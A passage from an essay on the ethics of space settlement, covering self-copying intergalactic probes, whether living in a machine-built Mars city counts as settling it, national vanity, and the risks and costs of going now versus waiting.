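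The mirrors would then power the launch of a huge number of probes, each carrying a 30-gram machine that could land on an asteroid and copy itself. Armstrong and Sandberg compare this machine to an acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram and grows into a tree that makes more acorns. The size of the probe depends on how it slows down at its destination.

| Braking method | Launch mass of each probe | Speed (share of light speed) | Galaxies within reach | Probes launched | Time to collect the energy |
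|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 50% | 116 million | 231 million | 30 minutes |
| Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 80% | 762 million | 1.5 billion | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 5 kg | 99% | 4.13 billion | 165 billion | 2.3 hours |
| None, relying on the expansion of the universe | 1 kg | 99% | 4.13 billion | 165 billion | 24 minutes |

If the self-copying machine weighed 500 tonnes instead of 30 grams, the longest time would rise from six hours to 11,400 years, which is still very short by astronomical standards. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest. With ten times as many large dust particles, reaching beyond the nearest few galaxies would be hard.

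"Eternity in Six Hours" includes a joke about a President of the Solar System who asks everyone to switch off their virtual reality sets for six hours so that the probes can be launched. That would be a small part for people to play in settling the universe. The engineers who designed the first probe would have achieved something real, but machines would do everything after that, in places no engineer would ever see.

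Armstrong and Sandberg consider sending people. A ship with human couples, life support and an onboard factory would technically count as a self-copying probe, but it would weigh thousands of tonnes, and its crew would have serious social problems. Distance is a bigger problem. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light years away. Even at 99% of the speed of light, when time on board runs about seven times slower, the journey would take more than 350,000 years for the passengers.

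People would probably never settle other galaxies by themselves, so the loss argument hardly applies there. It does apply to the Moon and Mars, and perhaps to the nearest stars. At 80% of light speed, the trip to the closest would take a little over five years, not counting the extra time needed to speed up and slow down.

### Settling or moving in

Suppose machines build a city on Mars, with air, farms and a hospital, and 10,000 people then move there. Brasília began a little like this. Tens of thousands of labourers built Brazil's new capital in under four years, and in 1960 civil servants from Rio de Janeiro started moving into flats there. Few people would call the civil servants pioneers in the way the labourers were.

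The Polynesians who reached New Zealand about 700 years ago crossed thousands of kilometres of ocean in canoes. Most of their tropical crops would not grow there, so they found ways to raise sweet potatoes in a colder climate and store them over the winter. This counts as settlement because their lives there depended on what they had worked out.

People can live in a place without settling it. The South Pole has been continuously occupied since the 1950s, but aircraft and tractors bring in the residents' food and fuel, and few people would say they have settled Antarctica. By the same test, the people in the Martian city would have moved in without settling Mars, and they might understand as little about their air supply as most people in flats do about their plumbing.

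Still, the residents would have a society to build. The civil servants who moved to Brasília found few schools, no old friends and no local customs, and they formed a community over the following decades. Machines could write a constitution for Mars and plan the festivals, but the residents would have to care about them. Much of what people admire in settlers, such as how strangers came to rely on one another, could therefore survive in a city that machines had built, though the residents would not have done the engineering or faced the danger.

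If it ever becomes possible to run a brain on a computer, a probe might carry people as information and produce them on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that one gram of diamond could store about all the world's data and every brain in Britain. People born on arrival would not have settled their world or moved to it, just as a baby born in Brasília today did not found the city or move to it.

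Settlers who wanted to do the hard work themselves could refuse the city and build their own shelters in the next valley, much as Sisyphus sends Heracles away in Dietz's example. Their work would be as difficult as ever, but if machines rescued them whenever the air ran low, it would be like camping. Many people find camping worthwhile, but it is a different kind of achievement from the Polynesian voyages.

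### Vanity, and whether settlement is worth doing

One objection is that great feats in space are national vanity. Critics can point to Kennedy. In the excerpts in NASA's *President John F. Kennedy at Rice University*, he argues that the United States needs "a position of pre-eminence" in space. Two months later, he was recorded in the White House telling the head of NASA that he was not that interested in space. Some of this continues in Artemis. A NASA official told the crowd at an Artemis II celebration that the programme would "secure America's leadership".

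A funder's motive doesn't settle what the work is worth. Medieval towns built cathedrals partly to outdo their neighbours, and the cathedrals are no less impressive for it. Kennedy also proposed in 1963 that Americans and Soviets go to the Moon together, which suggests that beating the Soviets wasn't his only aim. But the objection does weaken the claim that Apollo was humanity's achievement. Although the plaque on the lander reads that the astronauts "came in peace for all mankind", they planted an American flag nearby.

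People objected more to the cost than to the flag. On the eve of Apollo 11's launch, the civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy brought poor families and mule-drawn wagons to the launch site to protest spending so much on the Moon while Americans went hungry. Thomas Paine, the head of NASA, told him that he would cancel the launch if doing so would end poverty. Paine had a point, since nobody had offered to spend the money on food instead, but he didn't show that the landing was worth $25 billion.

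The more serious objection is that settlement may not be worth doing. Rees often points out that nowhere else in the solar system is as mild as Antarctica or the top of Everest. According to Book Marks' entry on *The End of Astronauts*, he and Goldsmith are skeptical that colonizing space has much intrinsic value, at least in the near term. A colony on the sea floor would also be very hard to build, and hardly anyone thinks humanity is missing out by not having one.

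Bradford's theory implies that a pointless colony would still be a valuable achievement because it took so much effort and skill. Hurka's implies that it would lack the extra value of reaching a good goal, and Knutzen's that it would have no progress-value. Settlement would then be like climbing Everest, which is a fine thing for people who want to do it but has a weak claim on everyone else's taxes. Rees similarly thinks governments should send robots and leave human spaceflight to privately funded adventurers who accept the danger.

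If space settlement is worth doing, it is probably for a reason that favours using machines. Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, wants a city on Mars so that humanity would survive a catastrophe on Earth. The city would have to make everything it needed, and if AI could build it decades sooner, anyone who believed Musk's argument should want AI to do it. So should anyone who wants to fill the universe with happy lives, because those lives could be happy whether or not the founders had struggled.

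### What waiting would cost, and what going would

People who want settlement for other reasons can be patient. Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could travel at most about 13 billion light years, and the expansion of the universe shrinks that distance by roughly one light year a year. That puts about one galaxy a year out of reach, from a total of more than 4 billion. The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks the lives lost to delay are enormously important, but he still argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that lowering the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would justify waiting more than 10 million years.

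So spending a century letting people settle Mars would sacrifice almost nothing, unless extinction came first. By this measure, the case for human effort is much stronger in space than in medicine or ending injustice. It is stronger still in pure mathematics, because the work doesn't kill anyone. Two space shuttle accidents killed fourteen astronauts in total. A detector that travelled to Mars with the rover Curiosity measured enough radiation to suggest that the flights there and back would raise an astronaut's risk of fatal cancer by about three percentage points.

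Adults can accept such risks for themselves, as mountaineers do, but a lasting settlement needs children, who could not consent to them. No one knows whether a pregnancy would go normally in Martian gravity, which is 38% of Earth's. A parent who took a child up Everest for the sake of the climb would be acting badly, and settlers who raised a child on Mars for the sake of the achievement would be doing something similar for the child's whole life. Machines could make the place safe first, and the settlers would have no good reason to refuse that help on their children's behalf. That would remove most of the danger, but the machines would also have done part of the work of settling Mars.

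This argument applies to people living in space, not to launching probes at every galaxy, which would endanger no crew but would be hard to undo. If microbes live on Mars, a careless robotic mission could destroy them as easily as a careless crewed one. Once self-copying machines had taken over the planets of other stars, later generations could visit those planets but never be the first to settle them. Waiting a thousand years would put about a thousand galaxies out of reach, but it would leave that choice to people who might know better what they wanted.
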